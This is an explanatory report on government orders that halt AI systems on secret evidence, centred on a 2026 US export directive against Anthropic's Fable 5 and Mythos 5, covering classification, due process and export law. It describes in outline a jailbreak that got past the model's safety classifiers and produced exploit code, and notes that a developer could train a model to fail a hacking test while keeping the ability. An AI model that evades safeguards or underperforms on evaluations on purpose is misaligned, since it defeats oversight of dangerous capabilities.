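# Classified and confidential evidence as the basis for halting an AI system

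## What counts as secret evidence, and who may see it

A government can order a developer to stop offering an AI system while withholding the evidence for the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the United States did so on 12 June 2026. It issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer in order to comply. Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and officials offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). The company tested a report that it only believed to be the basis for the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the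 government had published neither the directive nor its reasons.

A halt order is a binding government order, effective immediately, to stop training, offering or giving access to an AI system. The evidence for it is secret evidence if the government withholds all or part of it from the developer. Most of the law on such evidence developed in sanctions cases and reviews of foreign investment. AI cases also involve some material that those fields seldom handle, especially the results of tests on a model.

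### Why officials keep evidence back

How much an official could release without harm depends largely on why the evidence is secret. Suppose the evidence is an intelligence report that a foreign service has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer could do little damage with that fact, so secrecy here protects the sources and methods behind it. Sometimes the fact cannot be released without revealing its source. If five people attended the meeting where the theft came up, even a careful summary may point to one of them.

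A held-out test is an evaluation whose questions the tester keeps from the developer, so that nobody can train the model on them. A developer that had seen the questions in a hacking test could train the model to fail them without reducing its hacking ability. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Questions in a held-out test need little protection once the tester retires them.

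Some tests are also classified. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the benchmark's threshold, and agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, says the benchmark is secret because an adversary who knew it could work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. She adds that a developer's engineers may never learn how their model scored if they lack clearance. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, so a bad score does not by itself halt a model, but an agency with some other legal power could still use the score as evidence.

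Hazardous technical detail includes working jailbreaks, unpatched software flaws and the steps for making a pathogen. Keeping it secret protects the public from people who would misuse it. This is a good reason not to publish the detail, but a poor reason to withhold it from the developer, who is often the only party able to fix the fault.

Tips come from rivals, customers or whistleblowers. An administration official said that the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. This is thin evidence, because the Miami Herald took it from CNBC, which took it from Axios. Anthropic itself spoke of a jailbreak of Fable 5. Withholding a source's name can protect an employee from dismissal, and withholding part of a tip can protect a trade secret. But secrecy can also hide a motive, since a competitor gains when a rival product leaves the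 market. The accused company would want to raise that motive, even though it doesn't make the tip false.

Real files combine these reasons for secrecy. If the official's account is right, the June file held another company's tip about a technical fault. In that case, that company's name might stay secret while the details of the fault go to the engineers who can fix it.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

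Classified information is information that the state may by law disclose only to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules. An official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe, and only if it falls into one of eight categories. These include intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security, and weapons of mass destruction. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An unclassified tip or test result may still be confidential in the everyday sense, because someone promised discretion or because it contains a trade secret.

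To see classified information, a person needs a favourable finding of eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The need to know matters most in a dispute, because the agency that holds the file also judges who needs it. A developer may employ dozens of people with clearances and still learn nothing. In an emergency, however, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, keeping both the content and the number of recipients to a minimum. An agency that thinks a model is about to help kill people can therefore tell the model's engineers what to fix, which weakens the objection that the rules forbid it.

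A classification mark shows how much harm a leak would do, not whether the report is true. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but it gives only "authorized holders" of the information the right to challenge a classification, which excludes a developer denied access to the file. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but the panel that hears appeals from those reviews will not take a case while the same issue is before a federal court. A company that sues may therefore be unable to appeal to the panel until the suit ends.

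The table shows who can usually see secret evidence in the United States. Cleared counsel means the developer's own lawyer, who holds a security clearance and may not disclose what the secret file contains. Federal judges need no clearance and can read evidence *in camera* (in private) and *ex parte* (from one side only).

| Evidence | Developer's staff | Its cleared staff | Cleared counsel | Judge | Public |
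|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence report | No, save in an emergency | Only if the agency accepts a need to know | Only if the agency agrees | Yes, if the government files it | No |
| Held-out test | Often the score, not the questions | The score; questions at the tester's discretion | Possibly, under a protective order | Yes | Sometimes the score |
| Hazardous technical detail | Ideally those who must fix the fault | Yes, where the detail is classified and they must fix it | Possibly, under a protective order | Yes | No |
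| Tip | The allegation, seldom the name | The same; clearance rarely helps | Possibly the name too | Yes | Rarely |

Many of the cells depend on the agency's choice, and the agency is one of the parties.

### Secret from the public, the developer or the court

Evidence withheld only from the public may still have been examined by a well-informed critic. In AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official described a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all the classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". The official said, more cautiously, that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic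 took part in the test, so it presumably knows which account is closer to the truth, but the public has no way to find out.

This kind of secrecy weakens accountability and leaves other developers unable to tell what would get their own models halted. The White House has said that it will not publish the details of its testing framework. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* concedes that nobody approves medicines by secret methods, but it defends some reticence because a government would want to keep knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private anyway. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that by September 2026 federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could serve to hide corruption. Export rules offer a middle course. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five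 Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, they have published their thresholds for decades, such as key lengths for encryption, while the methods of assessment stayed classified. A similar approach would let a company work out its obligations without learning how the government checks.

Keeping evidence secret from the developer also makes errors harder to catch. The developer knows how its model behaves, which safeguards were running on a given day and whether other models can do the same thing. Without that knowledge, intelligent officials can read a file several times and still miss a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that the director of the NSA both sets the classified benchmark and decides which models meet it, with no outside party that has the technical expertise able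 to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. That would help more with faulty tests than with faulty tips.

If the court cannot see the evidence either, no one outside the executive branch checks it. Courts sometimes choose not to consider secret evidence, for good reasons. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed a law that barred American companies from distributing or maintaining the video app unless its US operation broke away from Chinese control. The government filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read, and the justices upheld the law on the public record alone. This was fair to TikTok, and it was possible because the public record was enough to support the decision. If a halt order rests entirely on secret evidence, a judge who sets that evidence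 aside has no basis for upholding the order.

### The administrative record and deference

When a developer sues over an agency's decision, the court normally reviews the administrative record rather than holding a new trial. This record consists of the documents the agency had before it when it decided, and the court asks whether they support the decision. If some of the documents are secret, the record is divided into an open record, which the developer may see, and a closed record, which only the agency and the court may see. A developer that first learns of an allegation after the decision has usually missed the chance to add its answer to the record.

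Judges also give weight to the agency's view of the facts, even when no secrets are involved. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, the governing statute made the agency's findings of fact conclusive if substantial evidence supported them. Judges defer more on national security, partly because they doubt their own ability to predict threats and partly because the constitution gives defence and foreign affairs to the elected branches.

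Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows both judicial deference and its limits. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that puts a company on a restricted list. A district judge ruled for Anthropic on 26 March 2026 in a 43-page opinion. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that a federal appeals court then refused, in four pages, to block the designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during an armed conflict. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court eventually blocked a key designation permanently, and an appeals court upheld another.

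Deference to the agency and secrecy make each other worse. A judge who already tends to accept the agency's reading of a document will be even more inclined to accept it if nobody present offers another.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and the risk of error

The constitution's guarantee of due process forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without fair procedure. How much procedure is fair depends on the case, and *Mathews v. Eldridge* supplies the usual test. A court weighs three things:

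1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the burdens that further procedure would bring.

Roughly, an extra safeguard is worth having when the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the loss an error would cause, is greater than the burden the safeguard places on the government. Courts do not calculate this, but the formula helps show where secrecy affects the comparison.

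Eldridge lost his disability benefits and argued that he should have had an evidentiary hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that such decisions depend mostly on routine medical reports by specialists, that a wrongly excluded claimant would get back pay, and that a full hearing for everyone who asked would cost too much. The Court also relied on the claimant's access to the evidence. Before the benefits stopped, the claimant received a summary of the evidence and the reasons for the tentative decision, could read everything the agency relied on, and could answer in writing.

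The private interest affected by a halt order is large, though courts may rate it below a person's livelihood. Secrecy does not change that interest, because a developer whose model is offline loses the same customers whether or not it knows why. The government's interest in stopping a dangerous system does not depend on secrecy either, but its interest in protecting a source does. That interest belongs under the third factor of the test and sometimes carries great weight. Secrecy affects the second factor most. It shuts out the developer, who is best placed to notice a mistake, and so raises both the risk of error and the value of any safeguard that would bring some of the developer's knowledge back into the process. It also makes the risk hard to estimate, because the developer cannot point to an error it has not seen and the judge has only the agency's account.

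Quoting an earlier case, the Court said due process requires an opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". Prompt review meets the requirement of a meaningful time. But a court could sit within days of a halt order, read the closed record carefully, find it persuasive and uphold the order without anyone able to rebut the evidence having seen it. Anthropic's main reply in June was that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. That reply needs checking, because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong interest in this finding. But a judge who had only the report would probably not have thought to ask whether other models could do the same.

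In his separate opinion in the TikTok case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the government must normally disclose its evidence so that the other side "has an opportunity to show that it is untrue" (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case*, 2025). At the hearing, he had said that there are ways to let opposing counsel read classified material and that American allies often use them, according to SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case*. Bloomberg Law reported that he later called on Congress or the judiciary's rules committee to act. One way to provide access is through cleared counsel, and another is through a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded party in closed hearings. Both let a lawyer see the evidence, but usually not the engineers who know what the model can do.

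## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In Anthropic's case, the engineers were able to review the main technical evidence, but no court examined it. The government withdrew the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after eighteen days, before any judge had ruled on them. Anthropic and the government have described the evidence very differently.

### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

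Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that stop the model from answering when a request looks like part of a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which left a margin for error before a user reached anything dangerous.

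The government had access to the model before the public did. Anthropic said that it had worked with US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers in the weeks before the launch, and that together they had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The government had also approved the release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That claim comes from one side only, but if it is right, officials changed their minds within three days, presumably because they had learned something new.

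They had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic confirmed all this on 30 June.

How the report reached officials is less certain. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relayed a claim that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding. It took the claim from Forbes, which had taken it from the Wall Street Journal and Semafor. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* credited Fortune with a similar account. Amazon's part in the affair is well supported,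 since Anthropic itself names the Amazon report, but press reports are the only evidence for the conversation with Bessent.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that restricted foreign access to both models with immediate effect. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent a greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute. The script first failed at 9:59 pm Eastern, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* said the company was given 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic's statement does not mention a 90-minute deadline, and Willison's log fits poorly with one.

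### What Lutnick wrote and what officials added

Reuters saw a copy of the letter on 15 June, and Bloomberg published it the next day. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). The term includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. He did not tell Anthropic to switch off the models for Americans, but the letter had the effect of a halt order because Anthropic had no licence and could not identify which users were foreign persons.

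Lutnick justified the restrictions by citing the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could gain access to the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, which is also fair, because he named a type of danger that the regulations recognise but offered no facts to show that it existed.

In conversation, officials talked about a jailbreak instead. The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak as well as anyone else. But a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't obviously explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic had to work out for itself how the legal and technical reasons were connected, and its public reply dealt almost entirely with the jailbreak.

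The table separates what Anthropic had in writing from what it heard or guessed.

| | Lutnick's letter | Officials, outside the letter | What Anthropic inferred | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Diversion to foreign military intelligence | A jailbreak of Fable 5 | A narrow jailbreak with little effect | Which foreign users, and what they could do with the models |
| Evidence | None | A verbal description | That a report it had read was the basis | Any test by the government before 12 June |
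| Origin | Not given | A "trusted partner", according to David Sacks, a former White House adviser | By 30 June, Amazon's researchers | Who told which official, and when |
| Way out | Apply for a licence | Address the security concerns | Block the reported technique | The standard for lifting the controls |

The last row draws on a Bloomberg report, carried by Fortune (2026), that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed their concerns. Such a promise is hard to rely on when the concerns are not in writing. Anthropic could fix the fault it knew about and still not know whether it had addressed all of the officials' concerns.

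### The government's case

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reported the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

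If that is right, it's a serious point against Anthropic, because a developer that refuses a specific request to repair a dangerous fault leaves officials with few mild options. A fix was possible, since Anthropic later built one in roughly two weeks. However, Reuters reported that the administration contacted the company on Friday, the day the letter arrived. If that was the first contact about the jailbreak, the request, the refusal and the order all came within a single day, and Anthropic may have refused to withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon without refusing to repair it. The messages between the two sides would settle this, but neither side appears to have published them.

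The accounts also conflict on what the jailbreak could do. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, summarised public reports that the method gave users access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic said on 12 June that the flaws were minor and already known. An outside expert with the Amazon report could check which account is more accurate. TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, had reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic. His view counts for more than Anthropic's, but it is still one person's judgment.

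Officials had some reason to worry about any bypass. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so the public version's safety depended heavily on them. News Anyway also relayed a SiliconANGLE report that a red-team lead at the British institute had claimed "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one. Progress towards a universal jailbreak would be a better reason for the order than the Amazon finding as Anthropic describes it, but no official has publicly said that the order was based on it.

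Many commentators looked to the intelligence agencies' test of Mythos for an explanation, because Senator Warner had mentioned it at a hearing on 11 June, the day before the order. AP reported that Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Neither AP nor Reuters said that the order was based on the test, though the timing is suggestive. Both referred to the model only as Mythos, and Anthropic had been giving partners an earlier version since April, so the agencies may have tested that version rather than Mythos 5. A test of what Mythos can do on government networks also would not show whether outsiders could get past the safeguards on Fable 5.

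Other observers doubted that security was the real motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't show that the jailbreak was harmless, since an official can dislike a company and still be right about its product. But even an honest official cannot easily rebut the suspicion when the evidence is secret.

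### The legal route and the meaning of "export"

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Just Security explained that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fairly regularly sends such letters to American firms that sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and that a broader public restriction often follows. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, covered foreign persons everywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

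Lutnick cited two powers:

- Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries.
- Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department may set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

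The first power poorly fits a worldwide rule because it concerns a short list of countries, and Lutnick's letter also applied to Canadians and Britons. As for the second, four members of the House asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that they believe § 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

Both powers also apply only if there is an export. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is an export. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The rules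 also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that these opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

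The government has two main replies. The first is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way, so remote access can transfer something of value. But most users never attempt it, and the object-code rule suggests that a laborious route to the technology isn't enough to count as a release. The second reply, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions needed to develop a controlled cyber weapon. This avoids the problem of showing a release, because the user certainly receives the answer. But the department would have to say which controlled items the answers help to make, and Lutnick named none.

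The government's argument is strongest for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly, since the weights are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein pointed out that applying the control to them might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff until 26 June, and then only for Mythos 5.

A developer would also find it hard to get a court to review the evidence. Courts normally review an agency's record under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them set aside arbitrary decisions, but 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts actions under the 2018 export-control statute from that act's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Courts can generally still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers. For example, a court can decide whether remote access is an export without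 reading any secret evidence. The exemption makes it harder to challenge whether the evidence justified the order. A developer could therefore win or lose without any judge considering whether the jailbreak was serious, unless it persuaded the court that due process required a fair chance to answer the evidence.

### The Legion suit, 23 June

The first company to sue was a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup that makes drafting software for lawyers. It filed in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada and had relied on Fable 5. CNA reported that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot make up the progress it loses while its competitors continue to advance. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told reporters that the government could do the same to any other AI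 company, according to Business Standard.

Legion argued that the order exceeded what the export-control statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act allow, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which the emergency-powers act protects from some controls. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

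Anthropic did not join the suit and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. It had good reasons to avoid a second court fight with the government, since it was in talks with the officials who could restore its products and had recently filed confidentially to go public. Its absence would have made the evidence harder to test. Legion could argue about the meaning of "export" without Anthropic's help, but it had no inside knowledge of how Fable 5's safeguards worked and no copy of whatever evidence officials had relied on.

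*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order. The case ended without a ruling on the department's authority, and the government never had to defend its evidence in court.

### Partial approval on 26 June and withdrawal on 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter saying that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that the department, after evaluating the risk of diversion, was satisfied with the safeguards. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time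 and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which is odd if the jailbreak was the main concern. It makes more sense if officials cared most about who could use the models. A list of approved organisations let them control access to Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public and depended on its classifiers.

On 30 June, Lutnick announced that the department had withdrawn the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored access the next day. News Anyway wrote on 24 June that Anthropic had already brought Fable 5 back with nationality checks, and TechSpot reported much the same. Anthropic's dated statements and Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which left the restrictions on Fable 5 in force, contradict these reports.

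Lutnick said that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The known change is a new classifier, trained to catch the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government earlier access to some future models and faster warning of serious jailbreaks.

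### Anthropic's retest

Anthropic used the two weeks to examine the report with the government and Amazon. It says many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. It also says every model it tested, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin and none of the abilities specific to Mythos.

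If the retest is sound, it greatly weakens the case for singling out Fable 5, because an attacker gains little from jailbreaking a model to get something that an unrestricted one already provides. The open letter from cybersecurity professionals similarly described the Mythos models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of the signatories regularly use such models in their work, so they have both relevant experience and an interest in keeping access.

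But Anthropic ran the retest itself, and the published description omits what prompts the weaker models received, how many attempts they had and whether anyone told them where to look. Finding a flaw after a hint is easier than finding it unaided. Anthropic's two accounts also differ. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, and the exploit code appeared in the account of 30 June. Anthropic may not have seen that part of the evidence at first, but the difference is still a reason not to rely on an affected company's first description of a secret case.

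Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. The retest mainly addresses the first criterion. The government could accept every result and still worry that the same technique would work on more dangerous requests. Testers would have to try the bypass on harder tasks than those in the report to find out. Anthropic says the technique was narrow, but its account includes no figures from such a test.

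Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have held that view and still supported the order, because strong safeguards can have a serious flaw. Anthropic does not say whether CAISI tested the old safeguards before 12 June or only afterwards. If CAISI tested them before then and reached the same conclusion, Lutnick would have had a favourable assessment from his own department when he signed the letter.

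### What Congress asked and what it heard

Several legislators said early on that they had not seen the government's reasons. In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026), Senator Angus King was sceptical because of the administration's known hostility to Anthropic, while Senator Mike Rounds withheld judgment until he could get a briefing. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat advanced cyber capabilities as a security matter but warned against harming American companies and network defenders.

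On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it, and the names of the bodies that took part. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix it, and what would lead the Commerce Department to rescind the order. They offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary, so secrecy alone was not a reason to leave the questions unanswered. They requested a reply by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published one.

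In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a partial answer when he appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also said the government independently assesses frontier models.

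Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. In a review, officials from other departments might have asked why a power aimed at foreign military intelligence was being used against every foreign user, or whether anyone had tried the Amazon tasks on another model. The usual reason for skipping such a review is speed, which is fair when a model is already in public use, but it is a weaker reason for not holding the review afterwards, while the order is in force.

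Kessler's testimony is the strongest official statement that the government did more than pass on a rival's complaint, but he gave no date for the evaluation and did not describe its result. He may have meant a test of the Amazon technique or CAISI's earlier work on the model. According to MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, he said that national security concerns lay behind the restrictions, but nobody had disputed that this was the stated reason. He also told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process in the executive order of 2 June.

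### What disclosure changed and what remains unknown

Until Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein and Just Security could say only which statute Lutnick had probably used. The letter showed that he had relied on a provision about foreign military intelligence and had not identified any controlled item that the models' answers would help to make. This weakened the most promising legal defence of the order, but the letter revealed almost nothing about the jailbreak.

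Because Anthropic had access to the technical findings, its engineers could reproduce the reported behaviour, compare it with what other models did and train a classifier against it. Officials would probably have lost little by giving the company the report in writing on 12 June, since it already had a report that it believed to be the right one and Amazon's identity came out within days.

No official has said publicly whether the file held classified intelligence about a foreign service trying to use the models, or only the Amazon report. If it held such intelligence, Anthropic's retest missed part of the government's case, and the company could not have known. Otherwise, the military-intelligence finding was an inference from the models' abilities and a single bypass. It is also unclear how much the political relationship mattered. On 21 June, after meeting Anthropic's chief executive,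 Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit, President Trump said he no longer considered Amodei a national security threat. The first approval came five days later. The new classifier gives officials a technical reason for lifting the controls, but they have not said what result it had to achieve.

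## Checking an intelligence report before acting on it

If the June file did hold intelligence about a foreign service, someone in the government had to decide how much to trust it. That is hard to do well because an intelligence report is usually one person's account, relayed by several people. The official who reads it has rarely met the source, and sometimes nobody in the agency has.

### Questions about the source

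If the Commerce Department hears that a foreign laboratory is running a stolen copy of an American model, its officials should first ask who the source is and what they stand to gain. An engineer at the laboratory, a rival company and a man hoping for asylum may all be telling the truth, but each has a different reason to exaggerate.

The official also needs to know how the source got the information. The engineer may have handled the files, heard about them from a colleague, or only noticed that the laboratory's model writes like the American one. After two or three summaries, any of these accounts can reach Washington as "a source with access reports a theft".

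A second report helps only if its source learned of the theft independently. In circular reporting, a single account reaches an official by two routes and is mistaken for confirmation. For example, the engineer might talk to both an allied intelligence service and a journalist. If the service tells one American agency and another agency picks up the journalist's article, the official receives two reports that both originated with the engineer.

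Finally, the official should ask what else could explain the report and what would show it to be false.

| Allegation | Another explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Tools already on the market do the same thing | A tester gives the same task to other models and they succeed |
| Someone stole the weights | The laboratory trained its own model on the American model's answers | The developer's logs show no transfer large enough, or the suspected copy lacks quirks of the original |
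| A hostile group is misusing the model | The group uses a different model, or is boasting | Account records show no matching requests at the relevant times |

The developer holds much of the evidence in the last column. An official who must keep the allegation secret can sometimes still get that evidence by requesting a broad set of logs, without revealing which entries matter.

### Directive 203

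American intelligence analysts already work under rules that cover most of these questions. Congress demanded better standards in 2004 because of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to the National Intelligence University, a government school for intelligence officers. This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

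Under the directive, analysts must describe whatever affects the quality of a source, including access, motive, possible bias, expertise, the age of the information and the chance of deception. They must separate what the source reported from what they assume or conclude. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when an unlikely event would do great harm, and, where appropriate, identify what new information would change their judgment.

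To state how likely something is, analysts choose from two parallel sets of terms, which the directive strongly encourages them not to mix.

| Probability | Term | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
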